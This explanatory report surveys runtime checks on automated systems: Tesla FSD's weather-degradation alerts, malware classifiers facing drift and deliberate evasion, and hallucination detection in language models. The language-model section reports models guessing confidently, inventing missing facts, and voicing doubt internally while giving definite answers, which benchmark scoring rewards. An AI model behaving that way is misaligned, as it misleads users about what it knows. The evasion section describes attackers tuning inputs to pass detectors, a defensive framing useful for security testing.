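The number of crashes is uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing all crashes with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting during parts of the period. Owner complaints don't help establish the number, because NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists none for this case. A driver who got no warning and didn't crash may never have known that the check had failed.

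### Tesla's update and its position

Tesla submitted its report on the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the degradation check the next day. The timing suggests a connection, but NHTSA has not published evidence of Tesla's reasons. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

Tesla's analysis indicated that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. This is a weaker claim than saying it would have prevented them, because an earlier alert would count as an effect even if the driver still crashed. The analysis also implies that the update would probably have made no difference in the other six, but NHTSA doesn't explain why. The new version might still have missed the condition or detected it no sooner than the old one.

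Tesla also said on an earnings call in April 2025 that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation that glare causes. NHTSA refers to the call in the summary that closed the preliminary evaluation, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*. The agency has asked for the tests behind Tesla's claim. Even if the claim is correct, it covers only glare, not fog or dust.

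Tesla has published no detailed reply to the allegation. It did not immediately respond to a request for comment in March 2026, according to Ecoloauto's *L’enquête de la NHTSA sur le FSD de Tesla* (2026), which credits Reuters. Chief executive Elon Musk has defended the decision to drop radar. In a post quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, he wrote that vision had become so good that radar reduced the signal-to-noise ratio. He also argued that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and neural networks should be enough.

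Electrek's editor has published private messages in which Musk took a more qualified view. According to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), Musk accepted that vision with high-resolution radar would be better than vision alone, but said that no such radar existed, which Electrek disputes. "Radar Saves Us" is an internal document that Tesla gave to NHTSA. Electrek infers from the name that Tesla knew radar would have helped, but this is speculation because the document is not public.

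Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) reports Tesla's figures of 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with FSD engaged, compared with about 2.1 million for Teslas driven manually with active safety features on. These figures average over all conditions, so FSD could be safer overall and still give poor warnings in fog. Drivers also choose when to use FSD, so the two sets of miles may differ in difficulty.

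### Four ways the warning can fail

A warning fails if the check misses the condition, detects it too late, gives an alert that the driver doesn't notice, or leaves the driver too little time to recover. NHTSA's letter covers all four:

| Failure | What NHTSA asks Tesla for |
|---|---|
| Condition missed | Conditions the system can't recognise; the classifier's missed detections |
| Condition detected too late | Time from the first appearance of the fog, dust or glare to its detection, and from detection to the alert |
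| Alert not noticed | Colour, size, loudness, position and duration of each alert; whether the driver can dismiss it |
| Driver can't recover in time | Time from the alert until FSD disengages; studies of drivers' reaction times |

The published evidence concerns missed and late detection. NHTSA suspects that some drivers didn't know that conditions had impaired FSD or that they needed to intervene, but it has released no data on whether anyone overlooked an alert.

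The warning works only if all four steps succeed. In an invented example, cars enter 100 patches of dense fog. The check detects 90 of them, 72 (80%) early enough. Drivers notice 90% of these 72 alerts, or about 65, and recover in 80% of those cases, or about 52. Each step succeeds at least 80% of the time, but the warning works only about half the time. Perfect detection would raise the number of recoveries only to about 58.

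Improving one step can also make another worse. Lowering the threshold lets the system detect more fog, and sooner, but it also causes more false alarms. Drivers who see many unnecessary alerts may start to ignore them. NHTSA asks what Tesla changed after April 2023 to reduce false detections and the unnecessary braking they cause, and whether those changes increased missed detections.

### The 2024 change to the alert

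In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA wants to know why, and what studies Tesla did on how the changes affected drivers' ability to recognise that they had to intervene.

Tesla may have chosen a quieter alert because the check often flagged mild glare that FSD could handle, in which case a red warning with a sound would have exaggerated the danger. Tesla has not said publicly whether this was the reason. However, a driver has to be looking towards the screen to notice a silent message. A graded design could keep yellow for mild degradation and use red and a sound when the driver has to take over.

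The driver's expectations of FSD also matter. An attentive driver can see fog without an alert, but can't tell whether it is impairing the cameras. NHTSA lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk and asks whether each implies more capability than FSD has. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, someone asked whether he could text while using FSD, and Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". A driver who believes the first statement has little reason to take over in fog, and one who acts on the second may miss a silent alert.

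Tesla uses a cabin camera to monitor drivers as a safeguard, but Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) notes that, according to Tesla's manual, this monitoring does not activate if sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. Low sun is a common reason to wear sunglasses, so the cabin camera may not be monitoring the driver when glare impairs the cameras that watch the road.

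### How much time a driver needs

At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a driver alerted two seconds before reaching a stationary obstacle has 60 metres in which to stop. Hard braking at 7 m/s², a common value for a dry road, takes 30² / (2 × 7) = 64 metres, so even a driver who brakes instantly cannot stop in time.

A real driver also needs time to take over. If v is the speed, t the takeover time and a the braking rate, then:

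distance needed = vt + v² / (2a)

warning time needed = t + v / (2a)

The table applies this to 30 m/s and 7 m/s²:

| Takeover time | Distance before braking | Total distance to stop | Warning time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 30 m | 94 m | 3.1 seconds |
| 2.7 seconds | 81 m | 145 m | 4.8 seconds |
| 6 seconds | 180 m | 244 m | 8.1 seconds |

The middle row uses roughly the average from *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019), in which Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies. The averages in individual experiments ranged from under 1 second to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or doing a task that required looking away from the road. They responded faster to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual request, which is a reason to question the removal of the chime.

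The average takeover time is a poor basis for a safety limit because many drivers take longer. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, gave drivers in a simulator as long as they wanted to resume control, and the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. People respond faster in an emergency, so an urgent alert would produce shorter times. But researchers usually stop timing when the driver first steers or brakes, and regaining full control of the car can take longer.

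FSD drivers should already be watching the road, so some will react before any alert. Drivers also need less time to brake if the obstacle is moving. If the vehicle ahead is travelling at 20 m/s, the driver has to slow by only 10 m/s, and a two-second alert leaves about 1.3 seconds to start braking, which is enough for an attentive driver but not for one with the average takeover time.

Fog limits how early a system can warn of an obstacle, however well the alert is designed. If visibility is 100 metres, a stationary car comes into view 3.3 seconds before impact at 30 m/s, less than the 4.8 seconds an average driver needs. The check therefore has to respond to the fog itself, before any obstacle is visible. Slowing down also gives the driver more time. At 23 m/s (83 km/h), the same driver could stop within the 100 metres. NHTSA asks whether FSD brakes, slows or steers before or as it disengages.

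### Rules on leaving the operating domain

International rules differ depending on whether the driver has to supervise. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, which allows the driver to stop watching the road. When such a system nears the edge of its ODD, it must prompt the driver to take over, and it must keep driving in the meantime. For a foreseeable limit, such as the end of a motorway, the prompt must come early enough for the car to stop before that point if the driver doesn't respond. For an unplanned one, such as bad weather, it must come as soon as the system detects the problem. If the driver doesn't respond, the car normally waits at least ten seconds before it begins a manoeuvre to reach a minimum-risk condition.

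UN Regulation No. 171 covers assistance systems that the driver must supervise, the category closest to FSD. These systems must aim to detect when they reach their limits, inform the driver and hand back control in a manageable way. The driver is responsible throughout, so the regulation has no ten-second handover phase, unlike the rules for automated lane keeping.

China published a mandatory standard for more highly automated systems in July 2026. Digital Trends reports that the standard covers driver interaction and responses to hazards, and takes effect in July 2027. In Europe, the Dutch regulator provisionally approved FSD in April 2026, and an EU-wide vote could follow in December at the earliest. The United States relies more on investigating cars already on the road and requiring recalls when it finds defects.

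NHTSA originally wanted Tesla's answers to its 24 questions by 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those about the full list of alerts and the details of each crash. The question about the change from red to yellow kept its August deadline. By late 2026, NHTSA had not announced a recall or the end of the investigation, and Tesla's answers were not public.

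A ten-second rule would not by itself solve the problem that NHTSA is investigating. At 30 m/s the car covers 300 metres in that time, which is safe only if it can still detect what is ahead. A car that relies on cameras alone cannot do this when glare blinds them. It would have to detect the glare before the images became unusable, or start slowing down as soon as it alerted the driver to take over.

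## Malware and network-traffic classifiers: drift and deliberate evasion

Malware authors change their programs to get past detectors, so checks on malware classifiers have to cope with inputs designed to pass those checks as well as with gradual change in the data.

### Why security data change quickly

*Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) describes how malware authors add functions, disguise existing code and adapt their programs to new environments. They profit only while their programs go undetected, so better detection gives them a reason to change them. *Trident* (2026) notes that classifiers trained at a fixed time gradually get worse as a result. New legitimate apps and online services also appear every week, so no training set for network traffic can contain them all, according to *Fine-grained TLS services classification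 with reject option* (2022).

Correct malware labels usually arrive too late for a team to rely on the error rate, but a runtime check needs only the input and the prediction.

Security researchers use "concept drift" to mean any change in the data, not only a change in the correct labels. A run-time check can't detect a new malware family whose recorded features match those of harmless apps. *Are Existing Out-Of-Distribution Techniques Suitable for Network Intrusion Detection?* (2023) likewise warns that new network attacks, unlike images of new classes, may not look clearly out-of-distribution.

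### Conformal p-values and class thresholds

*Transcend* (Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues, 2017) compares new programs with those used to train the classifier. It uses nonconformity scores from conformal prediction, but applies them to judge a separate classifier's prediction. Transcend can't guarantee an error rate because drift violates the exchangeability condition behind TRUECAM's guarantee. It treats a poor match with the calibration data as a sign of drift.

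The check compares the new input's nonconformity score with those of calibration examples from the predicted class:

p = (number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (number of calibration scores)

A low p-value means that the input fits its predicted class worse than most calibration examples do.

Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending TRANSCEND*, applied this to Drebin, a linear support vector machine (SVM) that separates malicious from harmless Android apps with a flat boundary. Their nonconformity score is minus the distance from the boundary, so apps close to the boundary get the highest scores. Suppose five malicious calibration apps lie 2.0, 1.6, 1.1, 0.7 and 0.3 from the boundary. Their scores are −2.0, −1.6, −1.1, −0.7 and −0.3. The table shows three new apps that the classifier calls malicious:

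| Distance from boundary | Nonconformity score | Calibration scores at least as high | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | −1.8 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Each class has its own threshold. If the threshold for "malicious" is 0.3, the check accepts only the first app. If the threshold for "harmless" is 0.1, the check accepts an app labeled harmless with a p-value of 0.2.

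A simple threshold is the first quartile of the p-values of correctly classified calibration apps, which rejects about a quarter of such apps. Barbero and colleagues instead tried random pairs of thresholds. Among the pairs that rejected fewer than 15% of calibration apps, they kept the one with the highest F1 on the accepted apps. F1 combines the share of malware alerts that are correct with the share of malware that the classifier catches.

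This nonconformity score measures how close an app is to the boundary, not how unfamiliar it is. An app 10 units from the boundary gets a p-value of 1, even if it resembles nothing in the training data.

### The Android experiment

The original version of Transcend trained a separate classifier for every training example, which Barbero and colleagues estimated would take 1.9 years of processor time on their data. Their successor to it, Transcendent, includes two versions that need much less computation. One holds out a single calibration set and took 11.5 hours. The other divides the training data into ten parts, calibrates a classifier on each part in turn, and accepts a prediction if it passes most of the ten checks.

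They also replaced the original test data. Jordaney and colleagues had simulated drift by combining two different malware collections, which produced a sudden shift that was easier to detect than natural change. Barbero and colleagues used 232,848 harmless and 26,387 malicious apps from 2014 to 2018. They trained and calibrated on 2014 and tested on the next 48 months without retraining. The table shows F1 averaged over those months:

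| Check | All apps, without rejection | Accepted apps | Rejected apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| p-value, single calibration set | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| p-value, vote of ten | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.06 |
| Classifier's probability, single calibration set | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Classifier's probability, vote of ten | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Without rejection, the classifier became worse than random guessing in under a year. When it rejected apps using p-values and a single calibration set, its F1 on the apps it accepted stayed above 0.8 for two years.

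The check rejected an average of 26 apps a day, or about one in five, whereas a 15% rate would have meant 20 a day. The rejection rate rose each year as the malware changed. Barbero and colleagues recommend treating such a rise as a signal to retrain, so a check on single inputs can also reveal drift across a batch. They cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 samples a day, which would cover the rejected apps. When they instead chose thresholds to minimise rejections, the rejection rate stayed below 10%, but F1 on accepted apps was lower.

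The F1 of 0.00 on rejected apps means only that the classifier detected none of the rejected malware. It doesn't show, as they conclude, that the classifier would have got every rejected app wrong, because F1 ignores harmless apps correctly classified as harmless. The data contain about 14 malicious apps per day, so many of the 26 daily rejections must have been harmless, and the classifier may have been right about most of those.

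Barbero and colleagues attribute the advantage of p-values over probabilities to the statistical support that p-values provide, but part of the difference may come from how the search chose the thresholds. An SVM's probability normally rises with distance from the boundary, as the p-value does. With a single calibration set, a suitable probability threshold for each class could therefore reject almost exactly the same apps.

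### Results on newer Android data

Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, tested ten classifiers and four versions of Transcendent on apps from 2021 to 2024. Some classifiers had two confidence scores, which made 16 combinations. Each month the researchers labelled 400 new apps, chosen mostly by how uncertain the classifier was, and used them to update it. They also set each check to reject about 400 apps a month, or 11.7% of arrivals. The table shows averages over 30 months for three classifiers:

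| Classifier | Score used for rejection | F1, all apps | F1, accepted apps | Share of errors among the 400 most uncertain apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | Distance from boundary | 30.4% | 23.1% | 29.7% |
| Drebin | Transcendent p-value, vote of five | 32.2% | 38.2% | 27.2% |
| DeepDrebin, a neural network | Highest softmax probability | 38.5% | 31.1% | 30.3% |
| DeepDrebin, a neural network | Transcendent p-value, vote of five | 38.4% | 45.4% | 26.7% |
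| HCC, a network trained to group similar apps | Highest softmax probability | 39.1% | 25.8% | 27.4% |
| HCC, a network trained to group similar apps | Mismatch with nearest training apps | 39.1% | 43.2% | 17.2% |

Transcendent raised F1 on accepted apps by 6 to 7 percentage points, but rejection lowered F1 for nine of the 16 combinations. F1 can fall even when the check removes errors. Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 apps, of which 100 are malicious. It detects 40 of these, misses 60 and raises 40 false alarms, so F1 is 0.44 and the error rate is 10%. The check then withholds 20 correct detections, 10 misses and 10 false alarms. The error rate on the remaining apps falls to 8.3%, but F1 falls to 0.33 because the check withheld half the correct detections. These figures don't show how much malware the whole system catches, because analysts may identify the withheld apps correctly.

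No score placed more than a third of a month's errors among the 400 apps it rated most uncertain. CADE measures an app's distance from the centre of each class, and the 1% of apps closest to a centre had an error rate of 16.8%, about twice the average. The cause may be new malware that looks like a typical harmless app, which a distance score would accept.

Every method also lost between 0.8 and 1.6 points of F1 per month despite the updates. Using the p-values did not slow this decline. Herzog and colleagues set thresholds without labels instead of using Transcendent's own search, so their study doesn't directly replicate the earlier experiment.

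The choice of data explains some of the contrast with earlier results. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) compared Transcendent's data with APIGraph, another collection from the same years. Five detectors all scored higher on APIGraph. One likely reason is that APIGraph counted an app as malware only if at least 15 antivirus engines flagged it, whereas Transcendent's data required four. Malware that more engines recognise may be easier to detect. A high F1 on one collection is therefore weak evidence about performance on another, even one from the same period.

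### Rejection rates for network traffic

Network operators can set the threshold according to the share of traffic they are willing to reject. In *Out-Of-Distribution Is Not Magic*, Meiri, Dubin and colleagues (2025) tested how this choice affects detection. Their model used the size and direction of 100 packets to classify connections as malicious or harmless in one task, and by application in the other, which had eight applications. When they added unknown types of traffic, accuracy fell from 98% to 73% on the first task and from 94% to 74% on the second.

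They compared ODIN with GradBP, which measures how strongly an input would change the network's weights if training continued. Unfamiliar inputs typically produce larger changes. The table shows what happened when they raised the rejection rate from 10% to 30% of all traffic:

| Task and method | Unknown traffic rejected | Familiar traffic rejected | Accuracy on accepted traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
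| Malware, ODIN | 31% → 66% | 3% → 18% | 79% → 87% |
| Malware, GradBP | 30% → 82% | 3% → 12% | 79% → 93% |
| Applications, ODIN | 21% → 70% | 7% → 20% | 79% → 90% |
| Applications, GradBP | 20% → 59% | 7% → 22% | 78% → 87% |

The abstract on the conference website reports that detection improved by "up to 60%" while false detections rose by less than 10%. The abstract in the full paper gives 50% instead of 60%. The results show that these are percentage points. The largest gain in detection was 52 points, for GradBP on malware, where false detections rose by 9 points. In the other three cases, they rose by 13 to 15 points.

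The best method also depended on the rejection rate. At 10%, GradBP and ODIN were almost equal, but at 30% GradBP was better for malware and ODIN for applications. At 50%, GradBP rejected 98% of unknown traffic in the malware task, compared with ODIN's 75%, but it also rejected a third of familiar traffic. At ODIN's most accurate setting, nearly all the unknown connections it missed were ones the classifier had labelled harmless, which is the most dangerous kind of miss.

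Part of the gain from rejecting 30% of traffic instead of 10% is arithmetic. The published rates imply that about a quarter of the traffic in the malware test was unknown, so even a perfect detector limited to rejecting 10% of all traffic could catch at most about 40% of the unknown traffic. At the 30% setting, about 71% of GradBP's rejections were correct. If only 1% of traffic were unknown, about 6% of rejections at the same threshold would be correct.

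Meiri and colleagues also trained a classifier with an extra class for unknown traffic. In the malware task, it rejected 86% of unknown traffic and only 2% of familiar traffic. However, its training data included examples from the same collection as the unknown traffic in the test. Some of the harmless traffic also comes from a 2016 collection that *Confidence Driven Classification of Application Types* (2025) describes as too old.

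### Testing against an attacker who knows the check

None of these experiments shows that a check is secure. Real attackers wrote the Android malware, but they designed it to evade the defences of their time, not Transcendent. An attacker who knows how a check works can craft inputs that pass it. An attacker without that knowledge can still succeed through repeated attempts. If a check catches 98% of attempts and each attempt is independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 50 will pass.

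Checks based on the classifier's own output are especially weak against deliberate evasion. In the SVM example, an app that the classifier confidently calls harmless automatically gets a high p-value, so an attacker who fools the classifier by a wide enough margin also passes the check. A check that uses separate information adds an obstacle, although an attacker may still overcome it.

An adaptive evaluation measures how well a defence works against an opponent who takes it into account. A sound design includes these steps:

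1. State what the simulated attacker knows, what they can change and how many attempts they get. Testers usually assume knowledge of the classifier, the check and the threshold, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once the details leak.
2. Fix the threshold in advance and report how many ordinary inputs it rejects.
3. Test the classifier and check together. An attempt succeeds only if the classifier is wrong, the check accepts the input, and the program still does what its author intended.
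4. Try several kinds of attacker and report the most successful. If giving an attacker more freedom lowers the success rate, the test is too weak to support a claim of security.

Suppose an attacker who ignores the check fools the classifier with 70 of 100 programs, but the check rejects 60 of those, so 10 succeed. An attacker who tries to evade the check too fools the classifier with only 50 of 100, but the check accepts 45 of them. Testing against only the first attacker would give a success rate of 10% instead of 45%.

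### What robust detectors give up

Making a detector harder to evade often makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs. SecSVM, a hardened version of Drebin, spreads its weights more evenly so that no small group of features determines the result. Suppose four suspicious features have weights of 5, 1, 1 and 1, and the detector flags any program that scores above 4. A program with all four features scores 8 and is flagged, but without the strongest feature it scores 3 and is missed. If each weight were 2, the program would still score 6 without that feature and be flagged. But a program with only the strongest feature would then score 2 instead of 5, so the hardened detector would miss it.

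Other defences have different drawbacks. A stricter threshold rejects more legitimate programs. Developers can leave out features that attackers can easily change, but those features may help identify ordinary malware. Training on deliberately altered examples takes more computation and may protect only against similar alterations.

Tests by Herzog and colleagues show how the loss of accuracy from hardening a detector against manipulation can vary. SecSVM, a hardened detector, had an F1 of 26.8%, compared with 30.4% for Drebin, and declined faster. RAMDA, also hardened, had the second-highest F1 of the detectors tested, at 41.5%, so hardening doesn't always mean low accuracy. The tests covered only natural drift, so they don't show how well SecSVM or RAMDA resists an attacker.

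## Language models and robot policies: checks without a known training domain

A company that builds a product on a large language model usually can't compare new inputs with the model's training data, whereas the developers of a malware classifier can. The language model learned from a vast collection of text, most of which its developer has not disclosed, so outsiders can't measure how far a question lies from that text. The same model translates, writes code and answers medical questions, and good results on one of these tasks are not evidence about the others.

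Even full access to the training text would not show whether a language model will answer a question correctly, because a familiar-looking question can have an answer the model never learned. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew the date. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Text about birthdays is common, so a similarity or density check would probably accept this question. Kalai and colleagues list prompts unlike the training data as one of several causes of error.

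They also derive a lower limit on a model's error rate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. After pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, this rate should be at least roughly the share of such facts that appeared exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appeared exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can reduce these errors by teaching the model to decline to answer.

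Language models differ greatly in how often they decline to answer. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented species names, with instructions that allowed them to answer "NA" for an unknown species. About a third of the responses assigned the invented species to a category anyway. The rate was 0.5% for gpt-5-nano and 92% for llama-3.2-3b-instruct. A model that always answered "NA" would get a perfect score, so the test is informative only alongside results on real species.

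### Out-of-scope requests to a narrow assistant

A validity domain is easier to define when a company uses a general model for one purpose. A bank can list what its assistant should handle, such as balances, transfers and lost cards, and test the assistant on each. Requests about anything else are out of scope, whatever the underlying model learned in training.

The Alan Turing Institute describes two ways to detect such requests. Developers can train a classifier on examples from inside and outside the scope, or compare embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of a text. In an invented example, the bank stores embeddings of 5,000 past requests and accepts a new request if it scores at least 0.7 for similarity to the closest stored one. "The machine swallowed my card" scores 0.86 and is accepted, while "Write a poem about my cat" scores 0.2 and is refused.

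Requests near the boundary are harder to classify. "Should I move my savings into shares?" is worded much like "How do I move money into my savings?", but it asks for investment advice that the bank may not want its assistant to give. The Turing Institute warns that checks can reject legitimate requests near the boundary, that users may rephrase a request to get past the check, and that developers have to update the boundary whenever the system's abilities change. Labelled examples from both sides of the boundary help, but collecting them can be expensive.

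A scope check also can't show whether the answer to an accepted request is right. If a customer asks about a fee that changed last week, the request is in scope, but the assistant may give the old fee. Catching this kind of error requires checking the answer.

### Token likelihood

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the probability of a whole answer s to a question x is the product:

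P(s | x) = P(s₁ | x) · P(s₂ | s₁, x) · … · P(sₙ | s₁ … sₙ₋₁, x)

Longer answers automatically get lower probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a five-token answer has a probability of 0.59 and a 20-token answer 0.12. Developers often correct for this by averaging the log probabilities of the tokens instead of adding them.

Averaging doesn't remove the other problem, that the same fact can be worded in many ways. Suppose a model always gives Paris as the capital of France but splits its probability evenly among four phrasings, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". The entropy over exact wordings is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. For another question, the model has only two possible answers, "1912" and "1921", each with a probability of 0.5, so the entropy is 0.69 nats. A check based on this entropy would rate the first answer as more doubtful, although only the second involves any doubt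 about the facts.

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure uncertainty over meanings instead of wordings. Their method has four steps:

1. Sample ten answers to the same question from the same model, with enough randomness for the answers to vary.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. Another language model makes this judgement.
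3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescale the totals so that they sum to 1. If the model's developer doesn't provide probabilities, use the share of the ten answers in each group.
4. Compute the entropy of the group probabilities, −Σ p ln p.

The table uses the simpler version of step 3, which performed about as well in their tests:

| How the ten answers group | Calculation | Semantic entropy (nats) |
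|---|---|---|
| All in one group | −1 ln 1 | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) | 0.33 |
| 4, 3 and 3 | −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3) | 1.09 |
| Ten different meanings | −ln 0.1 | 2.30 |

The method is meant to detect confabulations, Farquhar and colleagues' term for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. When they asked a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. The two answers differ by one letter but fall into separate groups because neither implies the other.

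They tested six open models on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and arithmetic. For each question they drew one further answer with little randomness and checked whether it was correct. The table gives the AUROC for separating wrong answers from correct ones:

| Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True): the model's probability that its own answer is true | 0.698 |
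| Entropy over exact wordings | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activations | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy was consistent across model families and sizes, with averages between 0.78 and 0.81. P(True) improved with model size, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest it might become more competitive for very capable models. All six models date from 2023, so the ranking may have changed.

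Longer texts contain many claims, so they must be split up before checking. The researchers split GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people into claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers per question. They then averaged the semantic entropy across each claim's questions. This detected false claims better than two methods that asked GPT-4 to judge the claims. However, when the researchers withheld the 20% of claims rated most suspicious by each method, the remaining claims were slightly more accurate with P(True), one of those two methods.

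### Errors that the model repeats

If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, all ten fall into one group and the semantic entropy is 0. This can happen when the training text contained a common misconception or when the model makes the same mistake in reasoning each time. Sampling more answers won't help, because they all come from the same model. Ensembles can fail in the same way.

Correct answers can also get a high score. One model, when asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, answered "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. Both are right, but the year doesn't imply the exact date, so the method put them in separate groups. A request with many good answers, such as "Name a French river", would cause the same problem.

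The method also takes a lot of computation. Each question requires ten extra answers and, if all ten differ, up to 90 judgements about whether one answer implies another (45 pairs, each checked in both directions). That may be acceptable for a medical question but not for every message to a heavily used assistant.

### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from a network's internal activations. The simplest version uses logistic regression. If h is the vector of activations at one layer, w is a vector of learned weights and b is a constant:

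probability of an error = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

An accuracy probe learns w and b from questions for which developers know whether the model's answer was correct. In *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), Kossen and colleagues instead train the probe to predict whether semantic entropy is high or low. Developers then sample many answers only while training the probe, and they don't need to know the correct ones. As *ShED-HD* (2025) explains, both kinds of probe need only one answer at run time, which avoids most of the computation that sampling requires.

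Accuracy probes, such as the classifier on activations in the table above, can fail when the questions change. Farquhar and colleagues found that this classifier did worse when they trained it on one set of questions and tested it on another. A probe trained on trivia might learn, for example, that the model is often wrong about minor sports, which wouldn't help with medical questions. Semantic entropy needs no training on examples of errors and held up better on new kinds of question.

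A model's activations may contain information that its answers don't reflect. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) studied reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Their activations indicated whether a problem could be solved, but the models often failed to abstain when it couldn't. A probe that reads activations could therefore be useful even when a model's stated confidence is uninformative.

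### AbstentionBench and questions without an answer

Some questions have no answer that any model could give. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 language models on such questions, using 20 data sets with more than 35,000 unanswerable prompts. One of their examples gives a dog's prescribed dose per kilogram and asks how much to give her, without stating her weight. They distinguish six situations, shown here with invented examples:

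| Situation | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | What did Shakespeare eat on his 30th birthday? |
| False premise | When did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize? |
| Out-of-date knowledge | Who won last night's match? |
| Subjective | Which is the best city to live in? |
| Missing facts | A train travels for two hours. How far does it go? |
| Unclear intent | When did the war end? |

Only the third situation depends on when the model's training ended, so the benchmark mainly tests whether a model detects a fault in the question rather than a gap in its own knowledge.

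The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. A caveat or a request for clarification also counted as abstaining. Recall ranged from near-perfect on one set of questions about famous unknowns to almost zero on a set of medical cases with missing details. It hardly improved with model size across versions of Llama with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

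Kirichenko and colleagues found that training for reasoning made abstention worse. Two reasoning models had 24% lower abstention recall, on average, than the ordinary models from which their developers had built them. The drop also appeared in mathematics and science, the subjects that this training targets. The models often invented the missing facts. Some expressed doubt in their intermediate steps but then gave a definite answer. With one of the two models, allowing more intermediate steps improved accuracy on answerable questions, but abstention stayed the same or got worse.

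The researchers suspect that the training reward reduces abstention because it favours definite, checkable answers. Evidence from a series of models released at successive stages of training supports this: abstention fell after the stage that used such rewards. Instructions describing when to abstain raised recall without causing many more unnecessary abstentions, so a company can improve abstention without retraining the model.

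Another language model decided which responses counted as abstentions, and it agreed with human labels only 88% of the time. Small differences between models therefore mean little. The tested models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores don't show how well current models abstain.

### How accuracy scores reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers evaluate models encourages guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing someone's birthday at random therefore has an expected score of 1/365, while abstaining scores 0. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining.

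OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two rows of the table follow from the others:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Error rate among answers | 54% | 76% |
| Score per 100 questions if each error costs 1 point | −4 | −51 |

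The older o4-mini had higher accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini but gave almost three times as many wrong answers. With a penalty of one point per error, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores much higher than o4-mini, but it would have scored slightly better by never answering.

To make abstention worthwhile, Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being correct, its expected score is:

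p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p exceeds t. The penalty is 3 points with t = 0.75 and 9 points with t = 0.9. The rule is equivalent to Chow's rule for tissue slides, with t = 1 − c, where c is the loss from abstaining divided by the loss from an error.

The calculation shows that guessing raises accuracy scores, but it doesn't measure how much this has influenced any model's training. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it scored lower on accuracy than its predecessor, so developers don't judge models by accuracy alone.

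### Results from 2026

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the same researchers tested four newer models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They added a check that resembles semantic entropy with two samples. The model answers each question twice, then judges whether its answers are consistent. If they are, the system returns the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains.

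The paper reports accuracy and a score that subtracts one point per error, from which the other figures follow. Each entry in the table shows the result without the check and then with it:

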